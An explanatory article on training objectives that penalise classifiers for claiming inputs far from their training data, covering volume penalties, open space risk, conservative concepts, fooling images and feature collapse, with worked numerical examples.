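# Loss functions that penalise classifiers for overgeneralising to unseen inputs

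## Why ordinary classifiers claim inputs far from their training data

An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one class from a fixed list and has no way to decline. A program that sorts cats from dogs therefore returns "cat" or "dog" even for a photograph of a chair, often with high confidence. This failure is called overgeneralisation. Open set recognition deals with it when classes missing from the training set turn up in use, while out-of-distribution detection aims to flag inputs unlike the training data. One proposed remedy is to change the training objective so that it penalises assigning more of the input space to the known classes, which are those with examples in the training set.

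A classifier is trained on labelled examples, using a loss function that turns each of its outputs into a number that is small when the output agrees with the label. The loss function is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.94 gives a loss of 0.06, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The average loss over the training examples is called the training error, and training adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters, called weights, until this error is low. Most developers also add weight regularisation, a penalty that grows with the size of the weights (commonly the sum of their squares), because large weights allow the classifier to fit complicated functions to random quirks of the data.

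The training error is a sum over the training examples, so it does not include the classifier's outputs between or beyond them. Those outputs are a by-product of the classifier's mathematical form.

### Two regions that fill the plane

Suppose the input is just two numbers, an animal's mass x₁ in kilograms and its snout length x₂ in centimetres. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. With some invented weights, the score might be

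s = 0.2 (x₁ + 2x₂ − 24)

where a positive s means "dog" and a negative s means "cat". The points where s is exactly zero form the decision boundary, here a straight line. Everything on one side of it is a cat and everything on the other side is a dog, so each class gets half of the plane and both halves run to infinity. An animal weighing minus a thousand kilograms, with a snout to match, is a cat.

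Most classifiers report probabilities as well as a class, and they get them from a function called softmax. Softmax takes one score per class, raises e to the power of each, and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

The K probabilities always add up to one, and each belongs to a known class, so no probability is left for "none of these". With two classes, the formula reduces to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) for "dog", where s is the dog score minus the cat score. The classifier's confidence is the largest probability.

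| Animal | Mass (kg) | Snout (cm) | Score s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 4 | 3 | −2.8 | cat, 94.3% |
| Typical dog | 20 | 9 | 2.8 | dog, 94.3% |
| Mouse | 0.02 | 1 | −4.4 | cat, 98.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 30 | 107.2 | dog, over 99.99% |

The classifier assigns the mouse a higher probability of being a cat than it assigns the cat, and the horse a higher probability of being a dog than it assigns any dog. This happens because s is proportional to a point's distance from the boundary, so confidence gets closer to 1 as that distance grows. The training examples are fairly near the boundary, and almost all the rest of the plane is further away.

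A classifier that answers "unknown" whenever its confidence falls below, say, 85% still labels the mouse and the horse as a cat or a dog. In this example, the rule rejects only a strip along the boundary, where x₁ + 2x₂ lies between about 15.3 and 32.7 and an input could be either a cat or a dog.

In *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, Spigler (2017) gives the example of a linear classifier that is trained only on handwritten 0s and 6s and labels a 9 as a 6. Spigler also trained a small neural network on points from three thin rings in the plane. Without any correction, the network divided the whole plane among the three classes, including the empty middles of the rings.

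### Neural networks far from the data

A neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums, so its boundaries can bend. However, there is a proof that, for a large family of networks, training cannot close these boundaries around the data so that the network's confidence stays low everywhere far from it.

ReLU networks apply the function max(0, t) to each weighted sum in their layers. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions (polytopes). Within each region, the class scores are a linear function Vx + a, where V has one row for each class. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that if V has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 such that the network gives some class a probability of at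 least 1 − ε at the point αx. That probability tends to 1 as α grows.

The proof uses the ray from the origin through x. Because the polytopes are convex and finite in number, the ray eventually enters one and never leaves it. From there on, every score changes linearly with α, and the class whose row of V has the largest product with x increases its lead over the others at a constant rate. This lead grows without limit, so the class's softmax probability approaches 1. A confidence threshold fails in the outermost polytopes for the same reason it fails in the two halves of the cat and dog plane.

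Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating the condition on V. The serious restriction is that the input space must be unbounded. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. The researchers therefore took random noise images and multiplied each by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but when the researchers forced those values back into range, more than 98% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

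Many newer networks contain layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread. This breaks the straight-line growth on which the proof depends. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analysed infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on a squared-error loss. They showed that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output below a finite bound, however far away the input is. Without one, there is always some training set for which the output grows without limit. A classifier with bounded scores can still be very confident, because with two classes a gap of 7 between the scores gives 99.9% confidence.

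The other result, from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), is more of a challenge. They tested networks on eight datasets with inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as corrupted photographs, sketches and reviews from unfamiliar sources. The predictions tended to drift towards a constant, roughly the best guess one could make without seeing the input. In classification, this guess is the class frequencies in the training set. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in offsets dominate the output.

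The rule that confidence grows with distance holds exactly for linear classifiers and, in the limit, for ReLU networks along a ray. It poorly describes what happens to an ordinary photograph that gets blurrier or stranger. The measurements of Hein and colleagues fit both accounts. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.83 on noise and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. Confidence fell, but stayed far above the 0.10 of an uninformed guess among ten classes. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarially chosen inputs, and say that they cannot yet characterise when probabilities will drift towards the class frequencies. Even a network whose probabilities have drifted all the way there still returns a known class.

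### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gives the best-known demonstration within the range of valid images. The researchers used artificial evolution, which keeps the best image found so far for each class, picks one at random to mutate, and replaces the current best for any class in which the classifier gives the mutant a higher confidence. They had hoped for recognisable pictures but got mostly abstract patterns and static.

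Within 200 generations, the evolved images reached a median confidence of 99.99% on a digit classifier with a test error of 0.94%, though none of them looked like a digit. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the small training set was the cause, so they repeated the experiment on AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Evolving each pixel separately now worked badly, with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. A second method, which evolved a small formula that draws regular patterns, reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The main explanation Nguyen and colleagues suggest is that a classifier that only learns to separate classes may assign each class far more space than its examples occupy. A synthetic image can then lie deep inside a class's region but far from the training data.

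More recent architectures can still be highly confident about inputs far from their training data. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, started from a black image and changed one randomly chosen pixel value at a time, keeping each change that raised the classifier's confidence in a target class. On ViT-B/16, a transformer with layer normalisation, median confidence reached 99.6% with under 4% of the pixels altered. On ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, it reached 98.0% with about 1% altered.

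All of these images come from a search for high-confidence inputs, so they show that such inputs exist and are easy to find. They are weak evidence of how often one would turn up by accident. The drift towards cautious predictions is better evidence of that.

### What overgeneralisation is not

A classifier overgeneralises when it assigns an input to a known class without support from the training data. Kardan and Stanley (2016) argue in *Fitted Learning* that conventional networks overgeneralise because, although they separate the classes well, they do not confine each class to the region covered by its examples.

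Overfitting is a separate fault from overgeneralisation. An overfitted classifier has learned chance details of its training set, so its error is low on that set but high on fresh examples of the same classes. Developers detect overfitting with a test set of held-out examples, but this test cannot reveal overgeneralisation because every example belongs to a known class. The MNIST network of Hein and colleagues misclassified only 0.51% of its test digits, which is no sign of overfitting, yet its average confidence rounded to 1.000 on noise images that the researchers had adjusted to raise that confidence. The two faults may still interact. Nguyen and colleagues found AlexNet harder to fool on cats and dogs, which have many classes and many photographs in its training set. They suggest that the network may overfit less on these classes, or that fooling it may be harder because an image must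 score high for one breed and low for all the similar ones.

Softmax represents doubt between two known classes well enough. When a blurred image might show a cat or a dog, it lies near the boundary between those classes, and softmax gives each a probability near one half. An image of a chair calls for a different kind of doubt, about whether any of the known classes applies.

People most often confuse fooling images with adversarial examples, which are real inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier switch to a wrong class. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) contrasts this classical attack with a reversed one. The classical attack keeps the change below a limit and requires the label to change, while the reversed attack keeps the change above a limit and requires the label to stay the same, even when a person could no longer recognise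 the image. Only the reversed attack has to move far from the original input. An imperceptibly altered image of a cat still shows a cat, and a classifier should accept it, so rejecting inputs far from the training data does not necessarily help against the classical attack.

### Why small weights do not make a small region

Weight regularisation makes confidence climb less steeply, but it does not stop a classifier from claiming inputs far from its training data. Halving every weight in the cat and dog example, including the offset, gives s = 0.1 (x₁ + 2x₂ − 24). The boundary stays in place because s is zero at the same points, so each class still has its half of the plane. The typical cat and the typical dog drop from 94% to 80% confidence, the mouse drops to 90%, and the horse stays above 99.99%. A threshold of 85% would now reject the typical cat and dog but accept the mouse and the horse.

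In a network, the penalty favours functions that change gently, which tend to have simple boundaries. A straight line is simpler than a closed curve around the cats. If the line already separates the examples, the extra bends needed for the curve reduce neither the training error nor the weight penalty. If anything, regularisation favours leaving the cat region open. Hein and colleagues used weight decay, a standard form of the penalty, in all their networks because it reduces overconfidence, and the figures above show the overconfidence that remained.

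### The "unknown" answer and the accepted region

To reject inputs that belong to none of the known classes, a classifier needs an additional answer, "unknown". A developer can add it as an extra output or by setting a threshold on some score. The accepted region is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to a known class. An ordinary classifier has no "unknown" answer, so its accepted region is the entire input space. For example, a digit classifier for images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels assigns each of about 10^1888 possible images to one of ten digits, after training on 60,000 examples.

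A smaller accepted region is useful because a system can do something better than guess when its classifier answers "unknown". Hein and colleagues mention a car that falls back on its other sensors and a diagnostic system that calls in a doctor. Smaller regions also leave room for new classes. Kardan and Stanley note that adding a class to a trained classifier rarely works if the old classes already occupy the space the new one needs, and that merging two separately trained classifiers fails for much the same reason. But the region must extend beyond the training examples, or the classifier would reject all new examples of the classes it was trained on.

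## Writing the objective: training error, complexity and volume

To limit overgeneralisation, a loss function has to favour a small accepted region without shrinking it down to the training examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, calls the ideal a conservative concept: a rule that is simple, fits the examples, and counts as few other things as possible as members of the class. He introduces it with a guessing game in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. One player has a rule for numbers in mind and tells the other that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules agree with all seven answers. If the numbers run from 1 to 100, their sizes are:

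| Rule | Numbers accepted | Share of all numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 0.50 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 0.07 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0.04 |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but it accepts 99 as well as 3. A rule that only lists the old numbers is the smallest, but it rejects every new one. The two rules in between are conservative concepts because they are fairly simple and accept a few new numbers close to the old ones.

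Yudkowsky's main example is a machine that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. If none of the ten contained poison, the simplest rule that separates them may accept a burrito with botulinum toxin in it. A developer could add that burrito to the negative examples, but the rule might still accept one that contains ricin or radioactive iodine. A narrow rule has a chance of excluding all three, because the original five burritos contained none of them. But the rule can't be so narrow that it accepts only exact molecular copies of those five.

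It is not obvious how far a classifier should generalise beyond its training examples. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues discuss a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest description may include absurdly tiny screwdrivers, and the narrowest possible one includes only the 10,000 original screwdrivers, which the system cannot copy exactly. They want a description between these two, but they are not sure that "conservative concept" names a single natural category.

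### Turner's sum

Alex Turner, in *Open-Category Classification* (2018), proposed building this compromise into the loss function. He starts with the volume V, the share of the input space that the accepted region of a classifier f takes up:

V(f) = (inputs that f does not label "unknown") / (all possible inputs)

Assembled from the terms that Turner defines, the total loss on a training example x with the correct label y is

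L(y, f(x)) + λ1 R(θ) + λ2 g(V(f))

L is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. R is a complexity penalty on the classifier's weights θ, such as weight regularisation. The last term is the volume penalty, and λ1 and λ2 set the strength of the two penalties. The transform g rescales V, which is far too small for most realistic inputs. For example, an accepted region of 10^1000 digit images would be only about 10^−888 of the input space, which is negligible next to the other terms. Turner does not commit to a particular g.

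The aim is to minimise the average of this total. R and V depend on the classifier and not on the example, so averaging leaves them unchanged, and in practice the objective is

training error + λ1 R(θ) + λ2 g(V(f))

The volume penalty only works if the classifier can answer "unknown", since otherwise V is always 1 and the last term has no effect on training. No training examples need to be labelled "unknown", because the volume penalty alone pushes the classifier towards that answer.

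Turner thought this approach might have an advantage over methods that train an ordinary classifier and then get it to abstain, because the training itself favours a small region. He reported no experiment, but suggested comparing a classifier trained with the volume penalty to one trained without it, using an input space small enough to count every input.

### An example with 256 inputs

Images with two pixels and 16 grey levels per pixel make a space of this kind. The 16 × 16 = 256 possible images fit on a grid with one pixel's value along each side. Suppose the training set consists of ten cat images. Nine lie in a 4×4 block where both pixels have values from 3 to 6, with one in each corner of the block. The tenth is an outlier with the value 12 in both pixels. The smallest box that contains all ten is 10×10.

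The classifier accepts the inputs inside one or more rectangular boxes and answers "unknown" everywhere else. Its training error is the share of the cats that it leaves out. Its complexity is the number of boxes, at a cost of 0.15 each, and g leaves V as it is. The cost of a region is therefore

error rate + 0.15 × (number of boxes) + λ2 V

With λ2 = 1, six candidate regions have these costs:

| Accepted region | Error | Boxes | Volume | Total |
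|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| The 10×10 box | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| The 4×4 block | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | **0.31** |
| The block and the stray's cell | 0 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Ten single cells | 0 | 1.50 | 0.04 | 1.54 |
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The region with the lowest loss is the block alone, which rejects the stray, one of the ten cats. That error adds 0.10 to the loss. Stretching the box to include the stray would instead take in 84 more inputs and add 0.33, and giving it a box of its own would add 0.15 plus a small volume penalty. Turner expected this behaviour and was content for a classifier to get a few examples wrong if that kept it from generalising too far. Whether the outcome is good depends on whether the stray is, for example, a mislabelled photograph or a rare breed of cat, and the objective doesn't distinguish between the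 two.

The result also depends on the complexity penalty. If the penalty were 0.05 per box instead of 0.15, the block with the stray's cell would have the lower loss, at 0.17 compared with 0.21 for the block alone. A developer who finds that training discards too many unusual examples may therefore need to lower λ1 rather than λ2.

The region that minimises the objective also depends on λ2. Of the six regions, the 10×10 box has the lowest objective value when λ2 is positive but below about 0.30. The block has the lowest value from there up to 12, and above 12 accepting nothing does. Depending on where the nine cats lie, a smaller box inside the block might have a lower value than the block before λ2 reaches 12. This hand calculation shows which region on a short list minimises the objective, but not whether gradient descent on a real network would find that region.

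### What each term prevents

If λ2 is zero, the objective is 0.15 for the whole grid, the 10×10 box and every other single box that contains all the cats. These boxes are tied, so the accepted region depends on the form of the classifier and the details of training. A linear classifier accepts a half-space, like the half-planes that contained the mouse and the horse.

Without a penalty on the number of boxes, the ten single cells have the lowest loss, 0.04, but this classifier has only memorised its training set. Turner recognises this danger and relies on R to prevent it. This works in the grid example because R counts boxes directly. In a neural network, R is usually the size of the weights, which is only loosely related to the shape of the accepted region. Turner's proposal contains no evidence that an ordinary weight penalty would stop a large network from accepting only a small region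 around each training example.

Without the training error, the best region is the empty one, which costs nothing at all.

The way the terms combine matters as well. A comment under *Open-Category Classification* considers multiplying the loss by the volume penalty instead of adding the two:

g(V(f)) L(y, f(x)) + λR(θ)

An edit to the same comment rejects the idea because a classifier could reach a total loss of zero by labelling everything "unknown". On the grid, the empty region has an error of 1 and a volume of 0, so their product is 0. The complexity penalty is also 0 because the region uses no boxes.

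The product also fails at the other extreme. Once all ten cats are inside the accepted region, the error is 0, so the product is 0 however large the region becomes. Accepting the whole grid would give a loss of 0.15, the same as accepting the 10×10 box and slightly less than accepting the block alone. A volume penalty that is added instead still applies after the classifier has fitted every example, when it is most needed. The comment also advises against letting the volume scale the complexity penalty, since a tiny region could then have a very convoluted shape and incur little penalty.

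### How new examples enlarge the region

Suppose five more cats appear next to the stray, so that the six fill a 2×3 block. The 4×4 block alone now leaves out six of the fifteen cats, so its loss rises to 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.61. Two boxes, one around each group, have a loss of 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39, and the 10×10 box still has a loss of 0.54. The region with the lowest loss now includes the second group but not the empty space between the groups.

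One more cat in the second group would have been enough to justify a second box. With two cats out of eleven in that group, leaving them out adds 0.18 to the objective, while drawing a second box around them adds 0.16. Turner describes the same effect in general terms, saying that as similar examples accumulate, the training error from excluding them grows until it outweighs the volume penalty and the boundary moves out to include them.

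Because the objective averages the losses, a group's influence depends on its share of the training set. If the original data had ninety cats in the block and ten identical strays, the strays would still make up 10% of the examples, and the objective would still leave them out. Ten independent sightings are much better evidence of a real kind of cat than one, but averaging gives them the same weight. A developer could sum the losses instead of averaging them, which would make the penalties weaker relative to the data as the training set grows.

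Turner compares the moving boundary to version space learning, a family of methods that keep track of every rule consistent with the examples so far. The resemblance is only partial, because in version space learning a single contrary example eliminates a rule, as a "yes" to the number 7 would eliminate the bare list of four numbers in the guessing game. Under Turner's sum, a contrary example may only add to the training error.

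### Does conservatism need its own term?

More familiar methods can also make a classifier cautious. In the discussion under the article on conservative concepts, one reader asks whether the idea amounts to a simple classifier that avoids false positives, which are inputs accepted into a class they do not belong to. Another reader writes this as a loss that weights the false positive rate 100 times as heavily as the false negative rate and adds a regularisation term.

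This kind of loss can only count false positives among labelled examples. In the guessing game, the only negative examples are 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" rejects all three, so its false positive rate is zero, and multiplying that rate by a hundred adds no penalty. The grid has no negative examples, so there are no false positives to count. The volume penalty counts every accepted input, labelled or not, so it favours smaller regions in both cases.

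Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a deeper objection in *To me, the most natural way* (2016), which proposes keeping a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and making the object most likely to be a burrito. In the guessing game, this approach could produce caution without any penalty on size. If all four rules are equally likely, 13 fits the secret rule with probability 1, since all four accept it. The probability is 3/4 for 7, 1/2 for 9 and 1/4 for 99. A classifier that required a probability of at least 1/2 would reject 99.

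Christiano acknowledges that his method depends on having a good distribution, and says that Yudkowsky's does too. The dependence is serious. If a preference for simple rules gave "all odd numbers" a probability of 0.97 and each of the other rules 0.01, 99 would fit with probability 0.97, and almost any threshold would accept it.

In reply, Yudkowsky considers a system that searches for the most probable burrito. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, the highest probability might go to an object far fresher than any real burrito. The distribution might contain the hypothesis that a burrito can be too fresh, but Yudkowsky does not want to count on it. He concedes that a sufficiently rich set of hypotheses might turn out to be conservative in practice, but suggests that a direct preference for narrow concepts could be easier to engineer.

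Taylor and colleagues mention a definition that would bring the two positions closer, in which the conservative concept contains only the unambiguously positive instances. If that means the instances on which all plausible rules agree, then only the four known numbers qualify in the guessing game as long as the bare list counts as a plausible rule. The definition therefore needs a way to exclude the list as too narrow, which the complexity penalty provides in Turner's sum.

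Three days after his first comment, Christiano argued in another, *It seems critical to distin...* (2016), for separating two cases. In the first, developers hope that a system will extend the concept "burrito" to new data as they intended, and he feels hopeless about this case. In the second, a process can check whether something is a burrito, given enough time, and the only worry is that the system will make mistakes. A system that could learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then earn a high reward by sticking to it, so the developers would not need to build in conservatism.

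Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a tamper-proof judge that would recognise poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that the judge might only need to be somewhat more powerful than the system it checks. If it examined 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times as much computation on each one as the system had used to make it. He said the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a way for such a judge to win.

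Christiano's argument for leaving conservatism to the learner does not apply to a classifier trained once on a fixed dataset, because no judge is available to label the strange inputs. His pessimism about the first case still applies. A volume penalty can make the accepted region smaller, but it does not indicate which of the many small regions the developer had in mind. Where people can label new inputs during training, asking them about doubtful inputs may well help more than penalising volume.

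### Open space risk

Five years before Turner's proposal, researchers in computer vision had defined a related quantity. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), use the term "open space" for the part of the input space far from any known data, where there is no good basis for assigning a label. For a classifier that recognises a single class, let f(x) be 1 if it accepts the input x and 0 if it does not. Let S be a large ball that contains all the positive training examples, and let O be the open space within it. The open space risk is

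R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The ratio is the share of the accepted region inside the ball that lies in open space, far from the training data. Scheirer and colleagues present this formula as one of several possibilities.

They justify this with the principle of indifference, which gives all alternatives equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one. Far from the data, every label, known or unknown, would be equally likely. But a constant probability over an infinite space cannot add up to 1, so they compare volumes inside a finite ball.

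A half-space has almost the highest possible open space risk. Suppose that the training data fit into a ball of radius r, that the large ball has the same centre and radius R, and that everything between the two counts as open space. For a half-space whose boundary passes through the centre, the risk in d dimensions is

1 − (r / R)^d

If R is ten times r, this is 0.99 in two dimensions. In ten dimensions, it differs from 1 by one part in ten billion.

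Scheirer and colleagues then define open set recognition as finding the function f, within some permitted family of functions, that minimises

R_O(f) + λ_r R_E(f)

R_E is the training error, which they prefer to measure by the inverse of the F-measure. The F-measure combines the share of accepted examples that are correct with the share of correct examples that are accepted. The weight λ_r multiplies the error rather than the size of the region, so raising it makes the classifier accept more inputs, while raising Turner's λ2 makes it accept fewer. The objective has no separate complexity penalty, but the choice of permitted functions can serve the same purpose.

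The main difference from Turner's objective is that V counts every accepted input against the classifier, even the training examples, while open space risk counts only those far from the training examples. To compare the two on the grid with the original ten cats, we can call an input "near" if it is within two grey levels of some cat in both pixels. That makes 89 inputs near and 167 far.

| Accepted region | Inputs accepted | Of these, far from all cats | Volume V | Open space risk |
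|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 256 | 167 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| The 10×10 box | 100 | 55 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| An 8×8 box around the block | 64 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The 4×4 block | 16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

Open space risk is the same for the last two regions, whereas the volume penalty is four times as large for the 8×8 box as for the block. Open space risk lets the classifier accept inputs near known cats, where new cats are most likely to appear, and in this respect it is closer to the definition of overgeneralisation. However, someone has to decide how close to a known cat an input must be to count as near. If "near" meant within one grey level, the 8×8 box would carry some risk too.

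Open space risk also has a drawback that V lacks. Because it divides by the size of the accepted region, a classifier can reduce it by accepting more near inputs, without giving up any open space. If the 10×10 box is extended to include the 44 near inputs outside it, the classifier still accepts the same 55 distant inputs, but they are now 55 out of 144, so the risk falls from 0.55 to 0.38. V rises from 0.39 to 0.56. If a classifier accepts nothing, the risk is zero divided by zero, so an implementation needs a separate rule for that case.

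Scheirer and colleagues note that the ratio may be intractable to compute, and their own classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, uses a simpler substitute. They also allow hard limits on the training error, such as a maximum share of rejected positives or of accepted negatives, for uses like face verification where one kind of error matters most. The same approach works with volume. On the grid with λ2 = 1, the 4×4 block has the lowest objective value of the six regions that leave out at most 10% of the cats. If the limit is 0%, the best region is the block plus the stray's cell. Such a limit is easier to explain to a user than a value of λ2, but Scheirer and colleagues warn that there may be no classifier that meets the limits on both kinds of error.

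## Choosing the space in which volume is taken

The volume penalty discourages a large accepted region, but a region's size depends on the space it is measured in and on the reference measure, which sets how much each part of that space counts. Suppose a classifier accepts every animal between 2 and 10 kilograms as a cat, and the scales read from 10 grams to 100 kilograms. Its decisions are the same whichever axis is used, but the accepted region covers 8% of the range on a linear axis and 17% on a logarithmic one, where each tenfold increase takes up the same length.

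V is also the probability that the classifier accepts an input drawn at random from the reference measure. Choosing a measure therefore means guessing what unknown inputs look like. Turner's formula counts all possible inputs equally, which may be a reasonable guess for two measurements of an animal but is a poor one for photographs.

### Raw pixels

In most photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar values. Take grey images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 grey levels, and count those in which at least half of the 992 pairs of horizontal neighbours differ by no more than 16 levels. Most photographs should pass this loose test, but fewer than one in 10^172 of all possible images do. Nearly all the others look like static. This leads to the main objection to the volume penalty:

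1. V gives every possible image the same weight.
2. Almost all possible images are static.
3. A classifier can recognise static with a rule as simple as the test on neighbouring pixels. If it answers "unknown" to every image that fails, V drops below 10^−172.
4. Photographs of foxes, like most other photographs, pass the test. Rejecting them as well would lower V by less than 10^−172.

A cat and dog classifier can therefore bring V almost to zero by rejecting static, and still label every fox a dog.

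Replacing V with its logarithm helps somewhat, but the penalty would still mostly favour stricter tests for static. A logarithm responds to proportional changes, so shrinking a tiny region further does lower the penalty. But even if half of the images that pass the test were foxes, rejecting them all would only halve V, while requiring 60% of the neighbouring pairs to be similar, instead of 50%, would divide V by roughly 10^90.

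Despite this objection, a pixel-space penalty still penalises a classifier for accepting the noise images that fooled the networks in the earlier experiments, although training on random noise may teach it to reject them with less computation. The objection also depends on the uniform measure over pixels. In a space where foxes took up a noticeable share of the volume, rejecting them would noticeably lower the penalty.

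### The latent space of an autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks: an encoder that compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called its code, and a decoder that is trained to rebuild the input from the code. The latent space is the set of all possible codes. Turner proposed training a variational autoencoder, whose codes roughly follow a normal distribution, on the training images. A separate network then learns to classify the codes, and the volume penalty applies to that network. Each new image goes through the trained encoder before it is classified.

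Because the codes describe how the training images vary, a random code should decode to something more like a training image than like static, which partly answers the noise objection. However, the classifier now receives only the code, so if a fox and a dog have the same code, no penalty on codes can make it reject one and accept the other. Turner recognised this, and required a latent space with enough dimensions to keep unknown inputs away from the areas that known classes occupy. Training does not enforce this separation, because it includes no unknown inputs.

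A small example shows two ways an unknown input can go undetected. Suppose all training points lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, the encoder outputs the average of the two coordinates, and the decoder outputs that average for both coordinates.

| Input | Code | Rebuilt input |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), a training point | 5 | (5, 5) |
| (−95, 105) | 5 | (5, 5) |
| (1000, 1000) | 1000 | (1000, 1000) |

The point (−95, 105) has the same code as a training point, so a classifier of codes must accept it. It can be rejected by its large reconstruction error, which is the difference between an input and its rebuilt version. The point (1000, 1000) has no reconstruction error, but its code is far from the codes of the training points, so a small accepted region in latent space would exclude it. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder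 perfectly rebuilds some inputs arbitrarily far from its training data.

The two checks therefore complement each other. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, combined reconstruction error with a distance in latent space that accounts for how widely the known codes spread in each direction. The combination often improved detection over reconstruction error alone. A developer who follows Turner's set-up should probably keep the decoder after training and reject inputs that it reconstructs poorly.

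Some unknown inputs pass both checks. Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019), in *OCGAN*, trained an autoencoder only on images of the digit 8 and found that it also reconstructed 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s well. Some codes on a path between the codes of two 8s decoded to something like a 1. The encoder maps real 1s to such codes, in the middle of the known class.

Their remedy was to confine the codes to a bounded box, spread the known class's codes evenly over it, and train the decoder to turn every code into an 8. A 1 is then reconstructed as an 8, so its reconstruction error is large. Turner needs the opposite, because if the known class fills the latent space, V has to be close to 1, and the penalty can only reduce it by rejecting real 8s.

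### The classifier's own features

A developer could avoid the second network by measuring volume in the classifier's features, the numbers in its last layer before the class scores. The risk is feature collapse, in which the network gives unknown inputs the same features as known ones.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate it with two clusters of points in the plane, one for each class. An unconstrained network squashed the whole plane onto a line, because a position along one line is enough to tell the clusters apart. A point from an empty part of the plane landed on top of a class.

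They also tested two methods that attach a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain far from its training data, to a network's features. They measured how well each method told CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers using AUROC, the probability that a random unknown input gets a higher unusualness score than a random known one, so 0.5 is chance. Without a constraint on the features, the two methods scored 0.498 and 0.876. With a constraint that roughly preserves distances, they scored 0.959 and 0.958 respectively. The constrained versions also used a different network architecture, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

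The method at chance level still classified 93.6% of known images correctly. A toy experiment in *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) also supports the conclusion that test accuracy cannot reveal feature collapse. Measuring volume in feature space does not reveal it either, since long training tends to shrink the features of each class towards a single point, according to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026). The known classes then occupy almost no volume, even if the network maps many unseen inputs, such as foxes, onto those points.

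*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the usual countermeasure, a bi-Lipschitz constraint. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the distance between their features must satisfy

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

The lower bound keeps distant inputs apart, and the upper bound keeps similar inputs together. A network that turns the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features can't meet the lower bound for every pair, because any continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one gives some different inputs the same features. The constraint also preserves distances between raw images, and these distances are only weakly related to what the images show.

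*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that adding a decoder to the classifier did not prevent collapse, even though features that can rebuild the image must retain more information about it. Bi-Lipschitz constraints did reduce collapse, mostly through residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output.

Another option is to use fixed features from a large network trained on varied images. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, tried this on ten specialised datasets, such as satellite images and tissue slides. They scored each image by its distance from the training images in the feature space of DinoV2, a pretrained vision network, and set the threshold to accept 95% of known images.

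| Features | Images from other fields accepted | Unseen classes from the same field accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DinoV2, unchanged | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DinoV2, retrained on the known classes | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| Both in sequence | 3.2% | 65.2% |

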